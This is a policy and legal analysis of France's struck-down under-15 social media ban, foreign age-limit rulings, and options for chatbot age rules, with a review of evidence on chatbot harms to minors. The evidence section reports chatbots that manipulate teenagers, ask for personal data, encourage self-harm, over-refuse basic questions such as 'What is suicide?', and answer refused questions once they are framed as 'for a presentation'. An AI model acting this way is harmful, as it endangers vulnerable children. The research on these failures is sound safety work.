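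The Council had already struck down the ban, so it saw no need to rule on the Socialist deputies' complaint that the law was too vague about services with minor social features. It also did not examine the rest of the law, which included a ban on mobile phones in high schools.

### Reactions and the new draft

The ruling vindicated the Senate, whose committee had replaced the blanket ban with a list because of the Conseil d'Etat's advice. President Emmanuel Macron lost one of the main measures of his term. RTL's *Un revers politique pour Emmanuel Macron* (2026) described him as stung by the decision and pointed to EU law's constraints on the text.

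The most serious criticism of the outcome rests on those constraints. The government had warned the Council that if a minimum age was valid only when the statute also regulated age checks, France would have to choose between no minimum age and breaking EU law. Vallaud's group instead blamed the authorities, arguing that the Commission's guidelines already treated designs that encourage excessive use as prohibited, and that a general ban was a response to the state's failure to stop them. Both sides may be partly right. France cannot rewrite the platforms' duties on its own, but parliament also removed the list and the parental exception without a clear ruling that EU law forbade them.

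Within three days of the ruling, Macron asked the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, for a "legally robust" version of the ban, according to Satellifacts' *Interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux -15 ans* (2026). Satellifacts' *Réseaux sociaux / Interdiction* (2026) reported that on 14 September he announced the government was sending a new text to Brussels. According to Musset's *Le gouvernement ne lâche rien* (2026), the new text was meant to satisfy both the Constitutional Council and EU law. EU rules normally make a state wait three months after such a notification, so parliament probably could not adopt the text before mid-December.

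The new version favours removing addictive features over blocking whole platforms, according to *Écrans des adolescents* (Leduc, 2026). This largely meets paragraph 11, but it brings back the problem the government described in August, when it told the Council that only the Union could regulate platforms' features. Forbidding children to use services with certain features might solve this, because the prohibition would again fall on the child. But the government had argued that even a list based on features would indirectly impose conditions on platforms, and the Commission may now use that argument against the government.

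### Why the decision binds chatbots only by analogy

The struck-down ban covered only services where users communicate with one another, so the Council has not ruled on any chatbot age limit. However, a platform where users publish chatbot characters for others to find might have met the definition of a social network.

Addiction and isolation, two of the dangers in paragraph 10, are also the main complaints about companion chatbots, so a government could expect the Council to accept the same aims for a chatbot ban. Harassment and contact with predatory adults mostly do not apply to chatbots, because they come from other users. A government defending a ban would therefore have to rely on harms caused by the chatbot itself.

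A government might also argue that children lose less when they are kept off chatbots than off social networks, because they don't speak in public when they use a chatbot. The French government made a similar argument in August, when it told the Council that minors mostly watch and read on social networks and rarely post, but the Council still struck down the ban. The Council evidently valued access to other people's ideas even for children who published nothing, though it might give less weight to access to an invented companion.

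European law could make milder measures easier to adopt for chatbots than for social networks. The Digital Services Act fits stand-alone chatbots poorly, so the government would find it harder to claim that only the EU may regulate their features, and therefore harder to defend a total ban as necessary. EU law would still limit France's options, because the AI Act also regulates chatbots and the e-commerce directive restricts what a state can demand of services based in another member state.

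France might not write its own age limit for chatbots. Morin-Desailly told the joint committee that young people were more likely to turn to chatbots than to new social networks, and that the European legislation now being prepared would cover chatbots.

### Four age rules for chatbots

Suppose the French parliament considers four rules for children under 15. The first bans them from all chatbots, and the second bans them only from companion chatbots. The third lets them use chatbots only with a parent's permission. The fourth lets them use chatbots but disables certain features, such as romantic role-play or messages that urge the child to come back. Assume that each rule includes proper legal safeguards for any age checks, so that only freedom of expression is in dispute.

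| Test in the decision | Ban on all chatbots | Ban on companion chatbots | Age limit parents can lift | Limits on single features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on features, dangers and protections (11) | No | Partly: on the purpose, but not on protections | No | Yes |
| Wide enough exceptions (12) | Would need a great many | Would need a few | Parents can make them | Hardly needed, since access remains |
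| Spares services without established risks (13) | No | Depends on the definition and the evidence | Not until a parent agrees | Yes, if each feature's risk is established |
| Parents can decide (15) | No | No | Yes | Only if the statute provides for it |
| Considers the child's situation (16) | No | No | Yes, through the parents | Only by age |
| Likely result (17 and 18) | Fails | Uncertain | Probably passes | Best chance of passing |

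A **ban on all chatbots** would repeat the mistakes of the social media law on a larger scale. It would apply the same rule to a companion that flirts with a 13-year-old and a program that explains fractions, and it would cover customer-service assistants and translation tools unless the legislature exempted them one by one. It would also be harder to defend. The government could argue that all social networks share a harmful feature, but all that chatbots have in common is answering in ordinary language, which is hard to present as a danger.

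An **age limit that parents can lift** meets paragraph 15 directly. It also largely meets paragraph 16, because a parent can judge whether their child is ready for a particular chatbot. Italy, for example, requires parental consent for children under 14 to use AI. Such a limit still blocks children from harmless services until a parent acts, which is a difficulty under paragraphs 11 and 13. But the Conseil d'Etat proposed this kind of limit for networks with no known dangers, so it must have considered the burden acceptable.

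The details would matter, because the Council wants parents to be informed and to have some choice about the extent of access. The Senate's text is a useful model. A consent form for a chatbot could, for instance, let parents allow homework help but not role-play, or allow half an hour a day. Exempting educational tools would make the limit safer still, since children whose parents never complete the form could still use those tools.

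**Limits on individual features** fit the decision best. They target the functions that cause the danger, and the deputies who challenged the social media ban proposed them as a milder alternative. They also interfere less with expression because the child can still use the service. This makes a parental exception less important, though it would still help. California's SB 1119 combines feature limits with a parental exception by letting a linked parent change a child's default time limits.

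Feature limits could still fail if the legislature chose them carelessly. The Conseil d'Etat objected that the curfew hours were undocumented, so a French version of SB 1119 would have to explain why a session should end after one hour rather than two. Limits on what the chatbot says, such as a ban on declarations of love, would need a separate justification because they are content duties.

### The best case for a companion ban

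The argument for a companion ban starts from paragraph 17, where the Council objected that the social media ban covered "many" services without regard to their particular risks. A companion ban would cover one type of product and address a particular risk, that a child may come to depend on a product built to simulate a relationship. Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, write to their friends and read whatever they liked, so they would lose much less than under the social media ban.

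Supporters of a chatbot age limit could then argue that no parental exception is necessary. French law has long accepted that some things are off limits to children even if their parents do not object. The Conseil d'Etat proposed an absolute ban for dangerous networks and would have let parents decide only about the others. The government also cited the Constitutional Council's 2024 decision on blocking pornography sites, which did not question the general rule that nobody may make pornography available to minors.

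They could add that parents are badly placed to judge this danger. The Council had in mind parents who know a service's risks and safeguards. But a companion chatbot behaves differently with each user, its behavior can change over months, and parents do not normally see the conversations. A parent who tried the chatbot briefly before giving permission would learn little about how it would treat a lonely child months later. In the *Garcia* case, even the boy's therapist did not know about the app.

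This is a strong argument, but its first part resembles the government's failed claim that the danger was inherent in the services it had defined. To do better, a legislature would need a definition that picks out the dangerous products, and evidence that they are dangerous. The definition in the American GUARD Act would probably not be good enough, because it can cover a general-purpose chatbot that responds to "emotional disclosures". That bill also applies up to age 18, so a French government that copied it could not argue that older teenagers remain free to use the services.

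Paragraph 11's reference to existing protections is a further obstacle. Some companion chatbots may end long sessions, refuse romance and direct a distressed child to a person who can help, while others may do none of this. A ban that treated them alike would be open to the same criticism as the social media law. Parliament could avoid that criticism by banning only companions that lack specified protections, or by having a minister name the dangerous ones after consulting a regulator.

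A company can evade a list of named products by relaunching a banned service under another name, as opponents of the Senate's list stressed in July. The Senate's text addressed this by extending the ban to services that substantially copied the content or recommendation system of a listed one. A chatbot law could do the same for copies of a listed companion. A companion ban that used such a list, and covered only under-15s and products with documented risks, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld even without a parental exception. A ban on the whole category would depend on the Council adopting the lenient reading of paragraph 17.

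## How do courts outside France treat age limits online?

American judges disagree about whether a state may keep children off social media, largely because they disagree about which test to apply. Appeals courts have let Ohio, Florida and Georgia enforce limits similar to ones that trial judges have blocked in other states. Australian and Canadian courts use tests closer to the French one, although Australia's applies only to laws that restrict political communication.

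### How an American judge chooses the test

US states usually argue that an age limit does not regulate speech. Ohio and Florida both said they were regulating contracts between companies and children. If a judge agreed, the law would need only a rational link to a legitimate purpose and would almost certainly survive. Neither state persuaded its appeals court. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reasoned that the First Amendment applied because Florida's law determined who could speak and read on certain platforms.

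The judge next decides whether the law is content-based, and so subject to strict scrutiny, or content-neutral, and so subject to intermediate scrutiny. A law that names no topic or message is still content-based if the state can justify it only by referring to the content of the speech.

The choice between strict and intermediate scrutiny matters so much because the two standards treat milder alternatives differently. Under strict scrutiny, a single effective alternative is enough to defeat the law. Under intermediate scrutiny, a judge may not search for the least intrusive option, and the law survives if the state could reasonably think that the alternatives would achieve less.

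Courts have treated parental controls differently under intermediate and strict scrutiny. The trial judge in the Florida case thought the state should teach parents to use the controls that phones and apps already have. The Eleventh Circuit, applying intermediate scrutiny, accepted Florida's answer that parents were not using them. California had made a similar argument in an earlier strict scrutiny case about video games, but the Supreme Court found the remaining gap in parents' control too modest to justify a restriction.

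### Violent games and pornography

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to under-18s. American states may keep some sexual material from minors even when adults have a right to it, and California wanted the same power over violent material. The Court refused, saying that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

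California admitted that it had no proof that playing such games directly causes harm to minors. At best, its studies found a correlation with tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. The law also did not restrict other violent media, and a child could have any game that a parent or uncle was willing to buy. The justices thought this undermined California's case, because an adult's approval does not make a dangerous game safe. The French Constitutional Council, by contrast, criticised the social media ban because parents could not lift it.

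In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the US Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that a state with the power to keep minors away from this material may also require proof of age, so the law burdened adults only incidentally. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and called checks against government identification or transaction data "plainly legitimate".

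*Paxton* does not settle whether a state may keep minors from material they have a right to see, or whether it may check everyone's age to do so. Most of what children find on social media or get from a chatbot is lawful for them. But judges can apply the decision's view that age checks are a modest burden on adults. In *Netchoice stories*, a collection of posts from the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis recall warning that the ruling would be used beyond pornography. The Eleventh Circuit did rely on *Paxton* when considering how Florida's social media law affected adults.

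### Challenging a whole law at once

NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, brought most of these cases. It usually files a facial challenge, which asks a judge to block an entire law rather than its use against one company. The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had focused on the main feeds of the largest platforms. The laws might also cover direct messages, online marketplaces or payment services, where the free-speech questions could be different.

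A court must now work out everything a law covers and decide which applications are unconstitutional. It can strike down the whole law only if those applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. This can favour carelessly drafted laws, because a challenger has more to investigate when a law covers more kinds of service.

An age limit may be easier to challenge as a whole than a moderation law, since it makes every covered service do the same thing. Several trial judges have therefore decided that it raises the same free-speech question for every service. But that reasoning depends on children's right to use the services. If a court considers only the companies' rights, it has to ask what each company is expressing, and *Moody* becomes a serious obstacle to challenging the whole law.

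### Three judges, three answers in Ohio

Both problems arose in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, decided on 18 June 2026 by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio. A 2023 Ohio law requires parental consent before a child under 16 can open an account on a site where users interact, if the site targets children or is likely to attract them. Fines can reach $10,000 a day once a breach has lasted more than 90 days. A trial judge had permanently blocked the law. The appeals court reversed that decision two to one, but each judge wrote a separate opinion.

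Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny to Ohio's parental-consent law. He considered the law content-based because it lets officials weigh a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether it is likely to attract children, and because it exempts comment sections on established news sites. He nevertheless upheld it, reasoning that unsupervised use is itself the danger and that parental involvement reduces it. In his view, requiring consent was only a "marginal burden", and Ohio was not judging what children might read.

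Judge Kevin Ritz agreed that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law failed it. He could not see how a parent's one-time consent would prevent lost sleep or bullying months later. The law also covered sites without the features that Ohio considered harmful. Ritz quoted the trial judge, who compared the law to requiring children to have a permission slip to enter a library because it has a section for adults.

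Judge Alice Batchelder cast the deciding vote without saying whether the law was constitutional. She doubted that strict scrutiny applied and held that NetChoice had not made the showing *Moody* requires. After *Moody*, the trial judge had asked whether the parties wanted to add evidence, and NetChoice had replied that the record was sufficient.

Only Judge Clay found the Ohio law constitutional, although ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored* (2026) reported that the panel had found it "not unconstitutional". Two judges applied strict scrutiny and disagreed about the result. The decision therefore lets Ohio enforce its law but gives other states little authority for arguing that parental-consent laws survive strict scrutiny.

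Clay and Batchelder did agree that NetChoice could not rely on the rights of its members' young users. The two judges did not trust the companies to speak for children, because the companies earn money from children's attention and have them accept one-sided terms. Ritz pointed out that the Supreme Court had let a beer seller defend its young customers' rights. That precedent had also helped Character Technologies in *Garcia*.

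This part of the ruling could hurt chatbot companies more than social networks. A social network can still claim its own right to select and arrange posts, but a chatbot provider might fail to persuade a judge that the chatbot's replies are the company's speech. If the provider also cannot rely on its users' rights, it may have no free-speech claim left. A teenager or a parent would then have to sue instead. Batchelder noted that minors in Texas had already brought their own case against a social media law.

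NetChoice planned to appeal the ruling that reinstated Ohio's parental-consent law (So, 2026, *Split Cincinnati court rules to reinstate Ohio law on parental consent*). Calvert calls the ruling an unusual setback for the group (2026, *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*). Masnick and Gellis object that Clay gave one sentence to the problem of proving that an adult is the child's parent.

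Ohio's lawyer told the trial judge that the state's law relies on users to report their own age, and that companies need not check whether a child is lying. This weakens NetChoice's objection that the law makes all Ohioans hand over sensitive personal data before they can speak online, but it also makes the law easier to evade.

### Florida and Georgia

Florida's HB 3, passed in 2024, bars children under 14 from holding accounts on certain platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. It covers a platform only if all of these are true:

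- users can upload content or see what other users post or do;
- at least a tenth of its daily users under 16 spend two hours a day or more on it;
- its algorithms select content using data about the user;
- it has at least one feature the law calls addictive, such as infinite scrolling, push notifications or videos that play automatically.

A trial judge blocked the law in June 2025, but the Eleventh Circuit suspended that injunction in November by two votes to one. It found the law content-neutral because the law defines the platforms it covers by how they work and how long children use them, so a football video and a political speech are treated the same.

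The majority thought the law was narrow enough to survive intermediate scrutiny. Children could still use platforms without the listed features, view social media without an account, or use a parent's account. Companies could also offer children a version without those features, which the law would not cover. The trial judge had objected that some children might spend two hours online out of interest rather than addiction, but the majority left the threshold to the legislature. France's Conseil d'Etat deferred less to legislators when it rejected the proposed curfew's hours, which had no supporting documentation.

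Judge Robin Rosenbaum dissented and called the law plainly unconstitutional. *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media* (Calvert, 2026) describes the disagreement as a sign of wider divisions over the First Amendment. The November order was provisional, but the court has since reversed the injunction itself, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

On 15 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit also let Georgia enforce its law, which is broader than Florida's. It requires social platforms to check every user's age and to get parental permission before a child under 16 opens an account (MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026)). NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law*. In its 2025 order on Florida's law, HB 3, the court had called Georgia's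 law and several others "entirely distinct" from it because trial judges had found them content-based. A state in this circuit therefore no longer needs a law as narrow as Florida's to defeat an early injunction.

The Ohio and Florida cases also show that exemptions can lead American courts to review a law more strictly. Ohio's law let children comment on news sites without permission, which was one reason the court applied strict scrutiny. Florida's law exempted no subject and received the more lenient test. The French Constitutional Council, by contrast, objected that the social media ban had too few exceptions. An American state that exempted chatbots for education or news, as the Council's reasoning would encourage, might make its law harder to defend. Washington's exemption for educational chatbots carries this risk. A safer exemption would depend on how a chatbot works, such as whether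 it remembers past conversations or sends notifications.

### Texas, Virginia, Arkansas and the next cases

Trial judges outside France have mostly sided with the companies. In December 2025 Judge Robert Pitman blocked a Texas law that would have required app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded or bought an app. Pitman applied strict scrutiny and compared the law to making bookshops check each customer's age at the door. A 17-year-old would have needed a parent's consent to download a dictionary app as well as a companion chatbot. Texas appealed the ruling.

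In February 2026 a federal judge in Virginia suspended a law that limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changed the setting. The judge applied strict scrutiny. According to the ruling, as quoted by Ritz, the question was "whether there are less restrictive alternatives", not whether the law would work. Virginia's appeal reached the Fourth Circuit in March.

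The Virginia case suggests that California's SB 1119, which sets similar default limits for companion chatbots, may be vulnerable to challenge. If a one-hour default fails strict scrutiny for social media, California will need to show either that its law is content-neutral or that chatbots create a danger that milder measures cannot address.

In March 2025 a judge struck down Arkansas's 2023 parental-consent law for social media under strict scrutiny, while accepting that unrestricted social media use harms minors. In April 2026 a federal judge blocked a later Arkansas social media law.

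Two other cases show why an early ruling can mislead. In August 2025 the Supreme Court left Mississippi's parental-consent law in force while NetChoice challenged it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing alone, said the law was probably unconstitutional but NetChoice had not shown enough harm to justify blocking it at that stage. In Tennessee, NetChoice failed to get an injunction at first, but a federal appeals court revived its request in late August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026). Tennessee is in the same circuit as Ohio, so the Ohio ruling has not ended such challenges even within that circuit.

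From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1709 will bar platforms from using "psychologically exploitative" features on children aged 15 and under. Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate but coordinated suits against the law in California's federal courts on 4 November 2026 (Smalley, 2026, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*). They argue that it violates free speech and takes decisions away from parents. They also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

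Each company can give the judge evidence about its own features, which should help it avoid the gap Batchelder found in NetChoice's case. A ruling for California would help states defend similar limits on chatbots' notifications and memory. Section 230 would probably help a chatbot company less than a social network, because the company's own system produces the replies.

| Law | Main rule | Test | Outcome |
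|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2023 law | Parental consent under 16 | Strict, according to two of three judges | Appeals court lifted the block in June 2026; NetChoice said it would appeal |
| Florida HB 3 | No accounts under 14 and parental consent at 14 and 15, on platforms with listed features | Intermediate | Appeals court suspended the injunction in November 2025 and later reversed it |
| Georgia, social media law | Age checks for all users; parental consent under 16 | Strict in the trial court | Appeals court lifted the injunction in October 2026 |
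| Texas, app-store law | Age checks for all users; parental consent for minors' apps | Strict | Judge blocked it in December 2025; Texas appealed |
| Virginia, time limits | One hour a day by default under 16 | Strict | Judge blocked it in February 2026; Virginia appealed |
| Arkansas, 2023 law | Parental consent for minors | Strict | Judge struck it down in March 2025; another law blocked in April 2026 |
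| California AB 1709 | No "psychologically exploitative" features for under-16s | Not yet decided | Companies sued in November 2026 |

### Would a companion ban survive in America?

Courts cannot review the GUARD Act unless Congress passes it, and California's SB 1119 sets no age limit of its own. The social media cases still give a fair idea of how a judge would approach a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

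Applying the GUARD Act's definition of a companion requires reading what the chatbot says, so a judge would probably find the ban content-based. The government could reply that simulated friendship is a form of expression that can be about anything, as the judges in the Florida case said of social speech. But a chatbot that says "I missed you" conveys a message, and the ban exists because of messages like that.

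The GUARD Act's ban would probably fail strict scrutiny. The challengers could point to California's time limits, parental settings and rules on harmful replies as milder ways to protect minors, and the government would have to show that these do not work. Clay's opinion would not help the government much, because Clay accepted Ohio's law on the ground that parental consent was a small burden, and the GUARD Act would exclude a 17-year-old even if the parents approved.

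A legislature would do better to copy Florida's law. It could cover chatbots that remember users between conversations, send them notifications and keep many children talking for hours each day. It could bar only children under 14 from these chatbots, require parental consent at 14 and 15, and let children of any age use versions without those features. This law would have a good chance of being upheld in the Eleventh Circuit. It would also answer one of the French Council's main objections, because a company could keep its young users by making its chatbot safer.

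But features such as memory and notifications, which let a law stay neutral about content, are only a rough guide to which chatbots encourage emotional dependence. A law based on them would miss some of the products that worry legislators, since a companion with neither feature could still tell a 13-year-old that it loved them. The ban could also cover a general-purpose chatbot that remembered a student's homework.

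### Age checks on every chatbot

An age check is easiest to defend when it enforces a valid limit on what minors may use. *Paxton* would support checks for a chatbot that mainly produces pornography. But Texas's one-third threshold would be hard to apply to other chatbots, because a chatbot writes each reply on request and has no fixed stock of pages to count. A legislature would have to decide whether the threshold referred to what the chatbot can produce or to what users ask for.

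A law that required an age check for every chatbot would go well beyond *Paxton*. Adults would have to identify themselves before asking about tax or translating a menu, even though most of the chatbot's replies would be lawful for children too. Pitman's bookshop comparison fits such a law well. If the law also required parental consent, Clay's reasoning would give it only limited support, because he refused to endorse state censorship of information about American history or medical services, and children ask general-purpose chatbots about both.

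The Georgia ruling is the best argument for the other side, because the law in that case also makes adults prove their age to use services full of lawful speech. A state could argue that its own check only leads to safer settings for minors, so nobody loses access. That would reduce the burden on children, but adults would still have to prove their age. California's SB 1119 avoids much of the problem by letting a company skip the check if it gives everyone the children's protections.

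*Moody* might help a state defend a law requiring age checks on every chatbot. The law would cover customer-service bots that only track parcels, and a judge might want to know how many such uses there are before blocking the whole law. Challengers would reply, as Ritz did in the Ohio case, that the law imposes the same duty on every service. As a fallback, they could also ask the judge to block the law for particular chatbots on which people discuss politics, health or religion.

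### Australia's political test

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, even with their parents' permission. Children may still view whatever a platform shows without a login, as in Florida.

Australia's constitution has no general right to free speech. The High Court, the country's highest court, has inferred from the constitution's rules on elections that people must be free to communicate about politics. This freedom limits what parliament may do but does not give individuals a right. In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), most of the judges adopted a test called structured proportionality. Under this test, a law that burdens political communication must have a purpose compatible with representative government and be suitable, necessary and "adequate in its balance". A law is not necessary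 if an obvious and compelling alternative would serve the purpose as well with a smaller burden. Some of the court's judges have declined to use the test.

Two challenges to the account limit reached the High Court in late 2025, one from the Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group, and two 15-year-olds, and the other from the discussion site Reddit. The challengers argued that teenagers take part in political debate before they can vote, and that adults have an interest in hearing them. Reddit also argued that platforms can better protect children who have accounts, because accounts allow age-appropriate settings. That is a good argument against the limit's necessity, but a government can answer that platforms had years to make those settings work.

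The Australian limit applies to services where users interact with one another, so it does not cover a stand-alone chatbot. A ban on companion chatbots would be easier to defend in Australia than in France, because few people use them to discuss politics. A ban on general-purpose chatbots would burden political communication much more, since a 15-year-old may use one to compare party policies or draft a letter to a member of parliament.

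### Canada's bill and the French ruling

Canada's Bill C-34 would ban under-16s from social media. In *Thanks For Joining the Movement*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that the bill has the same two faults as the French law. It gives parents no say and does not consider the individual child, and it would make millions of people prove their age before the promised privacy safeguards were ready. Geist thinks the privacy part of the French ruling may matter even more for Canada than the part on expression.

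The French decision can be compared with Canadian law because Canadian courts also use proportionality review. Section 1 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows reasonable limits on expression that the government can justify, and the steps of the Canadian test largely match the French ones. Geist acknowledges that the French decision does not bind Canadian judges.

Canadian case law is more favourable to the government than this comparison suggests. In *Irwin Toy v Quebec* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban on advertising aimed at children under 13. It accepted that legislators may have to act on disputed social science to protect a vulnerable group, and it did not require them to choose the least restrictive measure imaginable. But the ban deprived children only of advertisements, and the toy company could still advertise to parents. The government would need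 a stronger justification for Bill C-34, which would take away a place where teenagers talk to one another.

The timing also differs from the French case. Geist warns that a Canadian challenge would come only after the ban was in force, unless a court suspended it first. By then, many people would have handed over identity documents or face scans, but the judges could see how the ban worked in practice.

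## How strong must the evidence of harm be, and how strong is it?

Courts differ on how much a state must prove before it restricts what children may use. Some accept a plausible risk. France's Constitutional Council wants established risks in the services a law covers, and American judges who apply strict scrutiny want a causal link between the service and the harm. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that some chatbots, especially companion chatbots, respond badly to children in crisis, but not that chatbots make children in general lonelier or more depressed.

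### Three standards of proof

The Supreme Court of Canada accepted a plausible risk as sufficient evidence of harm when it upheld Quebec's ban on advertising to young children, even though the social science was disputed. American judges come close to this standard under intermediate scrutiny. The Eleventh Circuit, for example, let Florida's legislature decide how many hours of use indicate a problem.

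In France, how much evidence the government needs depends on what it is trying to prove. The Constitutional Council accepted the aim of the social media ban without citing any studies, but objected that the ban could cover services whose risks had not been established. A government therefore has to prove more when a ban is broader. To bar children from five chatbots, for example, it would need evidence about the risks of those five.

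Strict scrutiny is harder to satisfy because uncertainty in the evidence counts against the state. California lost *Brown*, the video game case, partly because its studies were correlational. A correlation between chatbot use and loneliness would look the same whether chatbots made children lonely, lonely children sought out chatbots, or bullying caused both.

A state can justify some rules without proving that chatbots affect children in general. To forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm, it mainly has to show that they sometimes do so. Banning children from a whole service requires evidence that the service itself endangers them.

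### Should the law wait for proof?

JCOTS, a commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, argues for precaution in *AI Chatbots* (2026). It found little evidence of a causal effect across the population but still recommended legislation, because good research takes years, chatbots change in the meantime, and companies hold much of the data researchers need. Governments have also regulated other unsafe products because they seriously harmed individuals, without waiting for proof of harm across the population. The argument is especially strong for children, since today's 12-year-olds would be adults before a ten-year study ended.

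Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and rejects compulsory time limits and talk of addiction, but also thinks that recent suicides show a clear need for regulation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which rules to adopt. The more serious objection to precaution is that restrictions can also harm children. A ban might protect one child from a manipulative companion but deprive another of the only place they talk about abuse.

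Precaution is therefore a better argument for low-burden, reversible measures than for bans. JCOTS mostly recommends measures of this kind: rules on design features, compulsory transparency, and a review of each law's effects. A court that weighs benefits against harms could accept weaker evidence for a small restriction. A court applying strict scrutiny has less freedom to do so, because even a modest restriction on speech needs solid proof.

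### Which chatbots do children use?

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot, but estimates vary with the sample. JCOTS cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 64 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds had used one and 28 percent did so almost daily. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported two newer surveys. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, found that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90 percent of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had, but it recruited them through 21 schools and districts it already worked with, so they may not be typical.

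Far fewer teenagers use products sold as companions than use general-purpose chatbots. In the Pew survey, 59 percent had used ChatGPT and 9 percent Character.AI. Yet a Common Sense Media survey found that 72 percent had used an "AI companion". A British survey suggests that the figures differ because many teenagers count general-purpose chatbots as companions. When asked about their preferred companion, 78 percent named ChatGPT. JCOTS concluded that separating companions from other chatbots is not meaningful for policy.

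Emotional use of chatbots is common but not universal. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The rate was 24.1 percent among those aged 18 to 21, which implies about 16 percent among minors. *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England* found that about three-quarters of its participants had used generative AI, mostly for schoolwork and rarely for company.

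### What teenagers report

The largest survey of harms covered 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 47.1 percent reported at least one of 13 bad experiences. Almost a third said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information, and 23 percent felt manipulated or pressured. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), adds that 14.7 percent reported being encouraged to self-harm. The youngest teenagers were among the most exposed.

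It is unclear whether the 47.1 percent figure refers to chatbot users or to all the teenagers surveyed. The university describes it both ways, while *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) applies it only to users. If Gallagher is right, about 28 percent of all teenagers had such an experience. The survey also relied on teenagers' own accounts, without transcripts, and counted uncomfortable questions along with far more dangerous replies. It is good evidence that bad experiences are common, but not that 47 percent of either group was harmed.

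### Tests with invented teenagers

Researchers can check a chatbot's replies directly by posing as a child. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 15 companion and 10 general-purpose chatbots this way. One researcher played a teenager in three situations involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

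| Result | General-purpose chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

This is the best evidence for treating companions differently. It also suggests that a chatbot can discuss these subjects with a teenager and usually respond well, which weakens the case for a ban on all chatbots. But the sample was small, and the tests date from the first half of 2025, so a court would want newer results for the products now on sale.

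General-purpose chatbots also fail, particularly when the danger is not obvious. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests in which chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide much better than earlier versions had, but still missed warning signs spread over several messages. In one test with a fictional 13-year-old, 44 percent of the replies were harmful. When the tester said the questions were "for a presentation", the chatbot often answered ones it had first refused. Other chatbots refused even the question "What is suicide?", so stricter filters could block more legitimate questions.

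Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, a helpline staffed by people, so they may have a professional interest in the comparison. But they are right that scripted tests cannot show how real children confide in a chatbot or what happens to them afterwards.

### Do chatbots cause loneliness and dependence?

Children who turn to chatbots for comfort tend to have worse mental health, but researchers have not established why. The Jed Foundation found this pattern among its students, and its head of research told NPR that the data could not show whether the chatbot use or the poor mental health came first. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a Danish study in which high school students who used chatbots for social support were lonelier and had less support from other people. Loneliness and low mood also prompted them to use the chatbots.

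The scoping review describes a study that surveyed the same 3,843 adolescents twice, which can help separate cause from effect. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots in the second, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This counts against the claim that chatbots cause depression, although two surveys might miss a slow effect. It does less to weaken a French government's case, since the Constitutional Council treated addiction as a risk in its own right.

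Teenagers' accounts describe that dependence in more detail. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. Users described comfort and a chance to rehearse relationships, but also attachments that disrupted their schoolwork and social lives. People with strong feelings about companions are more likely to post about them, so the posts show that these effects can occur but not how common they are.

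Randomised trials are the usual way to establish cause, and the published trials on companionship are short and concern adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which some of the 183 participants chatted daily with an AI companion and others played word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* reports another small experiment, in which friendly chats with AI left participants feeling no more dependent on it than keeping a journal did.

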